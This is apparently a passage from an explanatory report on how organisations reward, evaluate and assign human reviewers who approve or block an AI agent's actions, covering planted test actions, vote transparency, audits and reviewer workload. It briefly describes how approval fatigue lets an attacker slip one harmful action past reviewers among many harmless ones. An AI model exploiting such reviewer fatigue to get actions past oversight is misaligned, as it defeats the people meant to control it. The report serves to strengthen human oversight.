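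How much the payment weakens a reviewer's incentive to check depends on what else the reviewer has at stake. In the illustration, a failure leaves a newcomer 0.50 worse off than a block would, with 0.40 coming from a personal share of the loss and 0.10 from reputation. A payment of 0.04 brings the newcomer to the efficient threshold and reduces the value of avoiding a failure to 0.46, a drop of 8%. Without the personal share, the same payment would reduce that value from 0.10 to 0.06, a drop of 40%. The objection therefore applies most strongly to salaried reviewers with no stake in the agent's work, the arrangement Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

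Failure protection also becomes hard to defend when approval requires near certainty. At the deletion's 99% threshold, the formula gives a payment of 100D. If D were worth an hour's pay, a reviewer would collect 100 hours' pay after approving a deletion that took colleagues 99 hours to repair. Still, if 99.5% of approved deletions were sound, the scheme would cost an average of about half an hour's pay per approval, compared with about an hour's pay for a success bonus.

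Few managers could explain such a payment to the colleagues doing the repairs. If the organisation capped the payment at 20 hours' pay, Lukyanov and colleagues' cheapest contract would pay the full 20 hours and add a bonus of about 0.8 hours' pay for each success.

Reviewers may not need this encouragement to approve deletions. The earlier reviewer whose career incentives led to a 97.6% threshold was already approving deletions too readily, and protecting them would lower that threshold further. Paying reviewers after a failure suits actions such as restarts, where the possible damage is modest and reviewers hold back out of fear.

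### Paying for accuracy when the AI is nearly always right

An organisation worried about careless approval might instead pay reviewers for being right. This works less well as the AI improves, because a reviewer who approves everything is also nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm might rationally respond by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or by dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures. The model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* similarly predicts that people will make less effort as AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions.

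*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises Bastani and Cachon's result. In its model, a worker receives an AI's output and decides how hard to check it. In one version, catching a fraction e of the AI's errors takes effort equivalent to e²/2 in pay. If a fraction p of the outputs are wrong and the worker earns R for each correct final answer, the worker chooses e = pR. To make the worker catch 80% of errors, the organisation must pay the following amounts.

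| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

The effort itself costs the worker only 0.32 in every row. Checking a random sample of answers doesn't solve the problem, because a sampled answer will almost always be right even if the worker never looked.

Yin and colleagues also prove that the cost grows without limit under any payment rule based only on whether answers are correct. But their proof requires the same rule to work at every level of AI accuracy, and an organisation that changes the rule as the AI improves can do better. In the same example, with one output in 1,000 wrong, the organisation could pay the worker a bonus only if a batch of 1,000 final answers contains no errors. This can sustain an 80% catch rate for about 0.8 per answer instead of 800. However, the scheme requires somebody to discover every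 error, and a worker who knows they have already missed one has no reason to keep checking the batch.

The model's payments never fall below zero, so it leaves out career penalties such as losing a job, which can cost a reviewer far more than one task's pay. But if the penalty for missing a harmful action stays the same while such actions become ten times rarer, fear of that penalty gives the reviewer only a tenth as much reason to check each action.

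Yin and colleagues' remedy is to insert some tasks in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus b to workers who correct the errors. If a fraction s of tasks are planted, the worker in the example chooses e = sb. If 2% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 40, the worker catches 80% of errors, and the bonuses cost an average of 0.64 per task however accurate the AI becomes. The paper's experiments assume that workers respond as the model predicts, so they don't test whether real people would.

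Incentives can also make people too quick to reject the AI's advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much overreliance on AI to badly designed incentives, and finds that dynamic bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also reduce reliance on the AI even when it was clearly better.

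### Rewarding visible checking

Another option is to pay for the check itself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The employer judges the worker by whether the task succeeds. The worker cares less about success than the employer does and bears more of the burden of effort.

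In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. A fairly efficient worker who is bad at checking gains 3.0 from working by hand and 3.1 from handing the task over unchecked. The worker therefore hands it over, and the employer's gain falls from about 7.1 to 4.9. The worker judges the AI's accuracy correctly and without bias, but avoiding the work is worth slightly more to them than the extra chance of success.

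A better AI can leave the employer worse off. In the same example, a more efficient worker would do the task by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the employer. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, that worker starts giving tasks to the AI without checking its work, and the employer's gain falls to 6.2. Huang and colleagues point out that such changes can be abrupt, because a small improvement in the AI can make a worker switch from one way of working to another.

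The researchers then add a reward for checking effort that the employer can see. The reward encourages more workers to check, but the benefit depends on how well they check. In the researchers' example, one worker for whom checking was not quite worthwhile starts to check, but catches only about 5% of the AI's errors. The employer's gain rises from 4.9 to 5.1, still far below the 7.1 from manual work. A worker who is slightly worse at checking doesn't check even with the reward.

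These figures don't carry over directly to approval gates, where a reviewer usually can't do the agent's whole task by hand, but the uneven effect probably does. An administrator who knows which query would expose an incomplete archive may run it for a small reward, while one who doesn't know may run several useless queries and collect the same reward. The developers who looked longer at code labelled as AI-written didn't review it more thoroughly, which is a reason not to pay for visible effort alone.

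### What planted actions can measure

Planted test actions let an organisation reward reviewers for finding danger. Reviewers can also show their skill before anything goes wrong, because the organisation already knows the right answer. Airports have for years used software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then immediately shows the security officer whether a suspected threat was planted.

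Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The officers knew the airport was monitoring them. The researchers compared the officers' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who caught more planted threats did better. For an officer with average odds of finding the item, a planted-threat score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a rise in the detection rate from 79% to about 85%.

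Those results are far better than those of Anthropic's hired testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Airport officers have training, certification and regular feedback, and finding a bomb in a bag is a different task from spotting a bad database command. Still, the comparison suggests that people can stay reasonably alert to rare dangers when finding them is a recognised part of their job.

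The number of planted harmful actions an organisation needs depends on how much its reviewers differ in skill. Suppose, as in the first example of reputation, that half of all reviewers are skilled and catch 80% of harmful actions, while the rest catch 20%. Each catch then quadruples the odds that a reviewer is skilled, and each miss divides those odds by four. The evaluator should therefore call a reviewer skilled if they catch more than half of the planted actions.

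| Planted harmful actions | Reviewers the evaluator classifies correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 7 | 97% |
| 9 | 98% |

Seven planted harmful requests are therefore enough to tell most good reviewers from bad ones. If one ordinary request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer would have to handle about 7,000 of them to give the same evidence, and the organisation would suffer the damage from each harmful request the reviewer missed.

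Real reviewers are unlikely to differ so clearly. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80% of plants from one who catches 70%, with 95% accuracy, takes about 200 plants. Airport officers' scores were also close together. Buser and colleagues found that it took an average of 214 plants to reach a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers, and 481 to reach 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. As officers' scores rose over the four years, the airport needed more plants to tell them apart, and the researchers advise replacing the easiest images.

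If planted items made up 2.9% of requests, as they did of images at the airport, a reviewer who answers 50 requests a day would see about seven in a week but need more than six months to see 200. A manager could use the first week's results to identify someone who needs help, but not to rank two competent reviewers for promotion.

A good test score could also protect a skilled reviewer's reputation without paying for failure. In the 80% and 20% example, a newcomer who catches six of seven planted tests has a reputation of 0.999, and one real wrongful approval lowers it only to 0.996. Without the test results, the same mistake would lower it from 0.50 to 0.20. The reviewer must keep checking to earn this protection, so it doesn't weaken effort as a payment after failure can. The protection works only if the evaluator still gives the test results their proper weight after a vivid accident.

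### Choosing the tests

Reviewers may become better only at finding the kinds of danger that appear in the tests. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. Extra trials that contained a known target, followed by feedback, helped students find targets in the ordinary trials without more false alarms. In one experiment the students looked for two letters, but all the extra trials contained the same one. The students became better at finding only that letter.

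Searching for letters is much simpler than judging a command. If every planted action deletes files, reviewers may not become more alert to commands that give too many people access to customer records. The extra trials also made up a sixth or more of the students' work, compared with 2.9% of images at the airport.

The tests must also look realistic, so that reviewers can identify them only by inspecting the command, which is what the organisation wants them to do. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had officers rate a sample of planted images. According to Buser and colleagues, the officers judged about a third of the cabin-baggage images to be visibly flawed and unrealistic. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing the AI's own past mistakes as tests, because they have no special pattern to give them away.

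Planting only harmful actions would reward a reviewer for blocking everything. Yin and colleagues' model avoids this problem by assuming that checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. At an approval gate, the organisation also needs to plant harmless actions, including some that look odd. Buser and colleagues note that airport systems that insert whole images of bags can include bags without threats to measure false alarms. Systems that project a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag record only whether officers find it.

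The two error rates then need sensible weights. For example, one reviewer might block 80% of planted harmful actions and 5% of planted harmless ones, while another blocks 90% and 30%.

| | First reviewer | Stricter reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost per 1,000 deletions if 10 are harmful | 248 | 396 |
| Hours lost per 1,000 deletions if 100 are harmful | 2,025 | 1,260 |

A manager who ranked two reviewers by how many harmful actions they caught in a test would always prefer the stricter one. That reviewer is better for the organisation only if harmful deletions are fairly common in real work. The test contains a much higher proportion of harmful actions than real work does, so the score must reflect how often real requests are harmful and how much damage they do.

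Somebody also has to collect and use the results. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that some American airports weren't sending screeners' scores on planted threats to the national database, partly because their software was incompatible. Officials therefore couldn't make full use of the scores to improve training.

### Judging the result or the decision

After a real accident, an evaluator can judge a reviewer by the result or by whether the decision was reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time. Suppose a careful administrator approves 1,000 deletions, each with a 99.5% chance of being sound. On average, 995 save an hour each and five lose 99 hours each, so the organisation gains 500 hours. Judging by results would count five approvals as mistakes, even though all 1,000 were reasonable when made because each deletion met the 99% threshold.

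Lukyanov and colleagues treat recording whether an adviser's decision was defensible at the time as equivalent to paying the adviser after a failure. Judging decisions this way can also address the objection about effort, provided that ignorance isn't accepted as an excuse. A reviewer who never opened the archive should be held responsible for what a sensible check would have shown. In the deletion example, a mistake loses 99 hours, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of approving a harmful command by more than about 0.17 percentage points.

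Judging reviewers by their decisions also works when they block a command. An experienced colleague can read the request and the reviewer's reasons, then say whether the command should have gone ahead. This could expose reflexive blocking that a record of accidents would miss.

It can also encourage reviewers to run extra queries just to fill the log. Assessors should therefore be able to criticise reviewers for checks that took too long for the risk involved, as well as for checks they missed.

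The reviewer's manager is poorly placed to apply this standard alone, because the manager knows how the action turned out, may have to explain the damage to a superior, and can make their own supervision look better by calling the approval careless. Even an evaluator with no obvious reason to shift blame may give the result too much weight. In research by Brazel and colleagues, auditors received lower ratings for justified investigations that found nothing.

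A more credible assessor would be an experienced engineer from another team who sees the request and the information available at the time, but not the outcome. The organisation could mix the disputed decision with similar approvals and blocks, most of which ended well, so that the assessor couldn't guess which one caused an outage. In a partly similar process at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, a quality-control team re-examined the bag's X-ray image after each covert test and reassessed how difficult the item was to find. But the team could know whether the officer had found it, which might have influenced the rating.

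Reviewers must also believe that the organisation will keep to the standard when customers are angry. Official guidance didn't seem to reassure India's loan officers. A written promise would be more convincing if the organisation published anonymised examples of reviewers who kept their responsibilities after reasonable decisions turned out badly. The promise would still bind only the current employer. A future employer might hear about the outage but never learn that an independent engineer had judged the approval reasonable.

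## What to record, show and send for review

An independent engineer can reassess a few disputed approvals, but managers will see most decisions as log entries or dashboard figures. Which figures they see affects how reviewers decide. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models experts who care about their reputation. These experts decide well when their employer sees only the results of their decisions, but may ignore their own judgement when the employer also sees what they chose.

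### Seeing results and seeing decisions

Prat's numerical example is easy to adapt to an approval gate. In the adapted version, half of the requested actions are harmful and half of the reviewers are skilled, but reviewers don't know whether they are skilled. Skilled reviewers always recognise a harmful action but can only guess about sound ones, while unskilled reviewers guess about every action. The evaluator eventually learns whether each decision was right, even when the reviewer blocked the action.

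If the evaluator sees both the decision and the result, and expects reviewers to follow their own judgement, a newcomer's reputation moves from 0.50 to one of these values.

| | Action was harmful | Action was sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocks** | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| **Reviewer approves** | 0 | 0.50 |

Blocking an action never makes a reviewer look worse than approving it and sometimes makes them look better, so reviewers will block even actions they think are sound. Once everyone blocks everything, half of the decisions are right and the evaluator learns nothing about the reviewers' skill.

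If the evaluator sees only whether each decision was right, a right decision raises the newcomer's reputation to 0.60 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.33. (Prat prints 0.40 for a wrong decision, but Bayes' rule gives 0.33.) The newcomer does best by being right as often as possible, so they follow their own judgement. They are then right 62.5% of the time, and the evaluator learns something about them.

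The bias can also favour approval. If skilled reviewers stood out by recognising sound actions, every reviewer would want to approve in order to look skilled. The bias disappears when skilled reviewers are good at recognising both sound and unsound actions. In the example, once they recognise at least 75% of sound actions, showing reviewers' decisions to the evaluator does no harm and helps the evaluator identify the skilled ones.

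The field evidence Prat cites is thin. Lakonishok and colleagues found that American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the fund managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Showing results can also backfire. *Costly transparency* points out that experts whose results are visible may choose whatever is most likely to be right, which hurts the employer if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If deletions require 99% certainty, a reviewer who is 98% sure that one is sound should not approve it, but will probably turn out to be right if they do. Evaluating reviewers by the number of correct decisions therefore encourages a bad approval. Counting the hours lost to each mistake would avoid this.

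### Override rates on a dashboard

A dashboard of override rates shows decisions without their results, which is the weakness Prat describes. A manager may think a reviewer who blocks 0.5% of requests is lazy and one who blocks 10% is obstructive. Reviewers will learn to aim somewhere in between, which they can do without reading the requests.

Suppose the team usually blocks 4% of requests, and two reviewers each receive 1,000 deletion requests, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer reads every request, while the other blocks every 25th request without reading it.

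| | Reads every request | Blocks every 25th unread |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Harmful deletions blocked | 8 | 0.4 on average |
| Sound deletions blocked | 32 | 39.6 on average |
| Hours lost | 230 | 990 |

The second reviewer costs the organisation four times as much but looks identical on the dashboard. Setting a target rate would make matters worse, even for honest reviewers, because the right rate changes whenever the agent or its work changes. Visibility alone may also distort decisions, as it did for Almog's Upwork workers.

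Override rates are still useful for checking the agent. If the whole team suddenly blocks more restarts, the agent may have become worse at diagnosing faults. For this purpose, the dashboard can group decisions by type of command and leave out reviewers' names.

Managers eventually need to see individual records, but Prat's analysis suggests that they should wait until they can also see the results. Prat notes that Swedish citizens can't obtain documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out. A company could similarly withhold individual approvals from managers for a few months, while giving immediate access to engineers who are fixing an outage.

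A promise to wait before looking at the records is hard to keep, because the manager always learns something by looking once a reviewer has decided. In Prat's model, employers gain most from looking afterwards in the cases where a promise not to look would have done the most good. Another team should therefore control access to the records.

### Hiding the AI's recommendation from the evaluator

Reviewers can't look skilled by overruling the AI if the evaluator doesn't know what the AI recommended. Weitzner suggests letting only the worker see the AI's prediction, but doubts this would work. The people who maintain the AI need to see its output, managers would be tempted to look, and hiding it would make skilled workers harder to identify.

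An organisation can't hide the agent's request from the evaluator, because the log has to show what the reviewer approved. It could hide the AI's separate label of the action as safe or dangerous. This would reduce posturing. It would also reduce herding, because reviewers could no longer expect the evaluator to excuse a mistake that the AI shared. But without that excuse, reviewers may block more actions that are sound.

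Another option is to give the reviewer facts without a verdict. The fuller prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested states an action's overall effect but doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer has no label to follow or reject.

Their experiment compared four prompts, with 20 volunteers using each.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
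| Short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the overall effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step only reorganised that information, and the estimate of its effect is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The better prompts also took reviewers at least twice as long as the short description, so an organisation that wants reviewers to use them has to send fewer requests.

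### Asking for an opinion before the AI's

People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias. Reviewers have to see the proposed command, but they could record how likely they think it is to be sound before seeing the agent's reasons or a risk label.

The reviewer must then be free to change their mind. Weitzner finds that making the worker's first answer final wastes the AI's information. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time, workers' first answers would be right 77.5% of the time. When workers saw the AI's prediction before answering, they were right 89.3% of the time, even with some posturing.

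As the experiments with Upwork workers and jurors suggested, recording a first opinion could make reviewers reluctant to change their minds, but could also protect them from blame. The organisation could hide first opinions from managers and let an independent assessor use them after an accident. Answering twice takes time, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

### Auditing blocked actions

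Auditing a random sample of blocked actions would reveal some that should have been approved, mistakes that usually stay hidden. An engineer could run a blocked command on a copy of the database, or check whether anyone still needed the records it would have deleted.

Prat's model helps show why a small audit might not be enough. Suppose that, in the earlier example, skilled reviewers recognise 80% of sound actions. If the evaluator always learns the results, reviewers follow their own judgement. If the results of blocks stay hidden, a newcomer's reputation is 0.55 after a block but averages 0.44 after approving an action that looks sound, so the newcomer blocks even those actions. An audit would have to cover about two-thirds of blocks to remove that incentive. This figure assumes that half of all requests are harmful, and auditing a smaller share of blocks might be enough in practice.

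A smaller audit can still lower how confident reviewers need to be to approve an action. In the earlier example based on jurors' verdicts, the evaluator discovered one wrongful block in ten, and a reviewer needed to be 91% sure before approving an action labelled safe. That threshold would fall to 78% if an audit also examined a random fifth of blocks, and to 65% if it examined half.

This would help with restarts, where 50% confidence is enough, but would make reviewers even more careless about deletions. The audit should instead count the hours lost to each mistake. If it covers one block in five, it should count each wrongly blocked deletion it finds as five hours instead of one, to make up for those it misses. If every wrongful approval is discovered and reviewers care only about this score, they will approve deletions only when they are at least 99% confident, as they should.

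### Written rules that protect approvals

A written rule to approve a certain kind of action could protect reviewers from blame, as Kentucky's bail recommendations may have protected judges. Such rules suit restarts and other actions that reviewers block too often out of fear.

A rule that protects reviewers from blame may lead them to approve anything it seems to cover. If a rule needs no judgement, software can apply it and nobody has to review the request. A rule for human reviewers should name the checks they must make. For example, it might protect someone who approves a restart after confirming that a second server is working and that nobody is in the middle of an update.

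Rules also become outdated, and people can be reluctant to change a limit they inherited, as loan officers in India were. An expiry date would help because somebody would have to decide whether to renew the rule.

### Adding a second reviewer

When two people must approve an action, either can stop it, so the rule already favours blocking. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) found that hiding individual votes strengthens this kind of bias. If a committee needs a large majority to accept a reform, and outsiders see only the final decision, members who care about their reputation vote against reform more often. The effect disappears when outsiders can see each vote.

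An example suggests why this might happen at an approval gate. Two reviewers must both approve each action. Skilled reviewers judge correctly 80% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, and both types are equally common. The evaluator sees only the joint decision, but eventually learns whether each action was sound. A newcomer then has the following reputation.

| | Decision was right | Decision was wrong |
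|---|---|---|
| **Both approved** | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| **At least one blocked** | 0.52 | 0.43 |

An action goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, so a wrongful approval reflects badly on both. A wrongful block hurts a reviewer's reputation less, because the colleague may have caused it. The newcomer's vote matters only if the colleague approves. Suppose the newcomer would be 50% sure that the action is sound if they knew the colleague had approved it. Blocking would then give the newcomer an average reputation of 0.47, and approving would give 0.45. If the evaluator could see each reviewer's vote, both choices would give 0.45.

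Levy also found that secrecy can lead to better decisions than public voting under the right voting rule. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) concluded that organisations may want public votes when committee members' fear of blame from interested observers is too weak, and secret votes when it is too strong.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* uses a model and an experiment to study a committee that must be unanimous to change the status quo, which is closer to a two-approver rule. Making votes public stopped members from combining what they knew, but reduced mistakes when the status quo was the right choice. Public votes may therefore suit deletions, where a mistaken change does serious harm, but they are less suitable for actions that reviewers could judge better by sharing information.

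Reviewers can get some of both benefits by recording separate answers before they talk, which also stops the second reviewer from copying the first. But a second signature doubles the work, and each reviewer may check less carefully, expecting the other to catch any problem. A second signature is therefore hard to justify for a restart.

### Separating reviewers from those who gain

A reviewer from outside the team that wants an action has one fewer reason to approve it. But a reviewer with no personal stake may block every doubtful action, as in Lukyanov and colleagues' model.

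The organisation could choose reviewers who care about the whole service instead of the requested task. An administrator whose goals include both preventing outages and avoiding delays has a reason not to approve a harmful action or block a safe one. Moving a reviewer to another desk changes little if the requesting team's manager still writes their appraisal. Complaints about blocked actions should go to the auditor, who can find out whether the block was wrong.

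### How many actions to send

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when software sends more actions to a reviewer who tires. Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, and a language model scored the risk of those that simple rules couldn't settle. Actions that scored above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who caught every risky action until reaching a fixed capacity. Each review beyond that capacity lowered the chance of catching a risky action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

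| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Risky actions missed at that share | Risky actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people acted as reviewers in this study, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are a poor guide to a real approval gate. Two-thirds of the actions counted as risky, and many of those needed approval but weren't necessarily harmful. The model does make clear that sending a routine action for review uses attention that a dangerous action may need later.

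An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

In responses to a 2026 US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should be sent to people for review. Singapore's guidance for AI agents similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set.

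Turan's analysis leaves out the reviewer's career, but sending people fewer actions also changes their career incentives. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month, 10 of them harmful. Software approves 900 routine requests, including one harmful one it misses, and people review the other 100, nine of which are harmful. The share of decisions that test a reviewer's ability to spot harm rises from 1% to 9%. The evaluator learns about as much about the reviewer each month as before, but from a tenth as many decisions, so each decision affects the reviewer's reputation far more.

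Filtering out routine requests also changes which mistake reviewers are likely to make. In the earlier example of a weak warning sign, the reviewer wrongly approved deletions when one request in 100 was harmful, but wrongly blocked restarts when one in ten was. After filtering, nearly one in ten of the remaining requests is harmful, so software should settle most of the restarts too. Otherwise, fearful reviewers will block many of them.

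The person who sets the filter may also worry about their career. They may be blamed if software approves a harmful action, but if a tired reviewer approves it, the blame may fall on the reviewer instead. This gives whoever sets the filter a reason to send reviewers too many requests, so someone else should limit the number.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override, reverse or disregard that output. These requirements don't cover how an employer judges, pays or promotes overseers, so an employer could give them a working stop button and still penalize them for using it.

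These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules will apply to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The high-risk categories might cover an agent that helps to run an electricity grid, but probably not one that maintains an online shop's database.

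### A design for changes to live systems

In this example, a company's agent proposes 1,000 changes a week to live systems. Eight engineers take turns as reviewers, with two on duty each week. The numbers below are starting points, which the company should adjust as it learns how its reviewers behave.

Software handles about 900 of the changes without human review, including most restarts and anything else that an engineer can undo in minutes. Mistakes with these do little harm, and reviewers who fear blame would tend to block too many. Reviewers handle the other 100, which include deletions, changes to access permissions and anything unusual. Each reviewer on duty gets about ten a day, which leaves time to query the database. If reviewers catch fewer planted harmful actions late in the day, the company lowers the daily limit.

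The software assigns requests to the two reviewers at random, except that nobody reviews their own team's work. Random assignment makes it easier to compare reviewers fairly. The reviewers' goals for the year cover both outages and delays, so wrongly approving a request and needlessly holding one up both count against them.

The prompt shows the exact command, the number of records it would change, the user's original instructions and the state of any backup. It includes no recommendation to approve or reject, because reviewers might follow one to share the blame or go against one to look independent. The software collects these facts itself, since the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake.

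For irreversible actions, each reviewer records an answer before seeing the agent's reasons or the other reviewer's opinion. They can then talk and change their minds, but the action runs only if both approve. Answering separately prevents copying, and talking afterward lets them combine what they know. The log records both final votes by name, so neither reviewer can blame the other for a needless block of their own.

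A written rule for common permission changes lists the checks to make and expires after six months. A reviewer who makes those checks keeps their standing if the change later causes harm. This makes reviewers less likely to block changes out of fear, but doesn't protect anyone who skipped the checks.

Each week, an engineer from outside the team examines half of the blocked actions and a similar number of approved ones, without knowing which were which. The engineer judges whether each action should have run, and the company estimates how many hours each mistake wasted. Including approvals makes it harder for the engineer to guess the reviewer's decision, and estimating the hours keeps a needless block from counting as much as a lost database.

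Every six months, the reviewers' manager sees each reviewer's estimated hours lost from both kinds of mistake and their results on planted actions. Most of the consequences will be known by then. The manager never sees individual override rates. Each reviewer gets two harmful and two harmless planted actions per week on duty, or about 13 of each in six months. That is enough to identify someone who misses most dangers, but not to rank the others.
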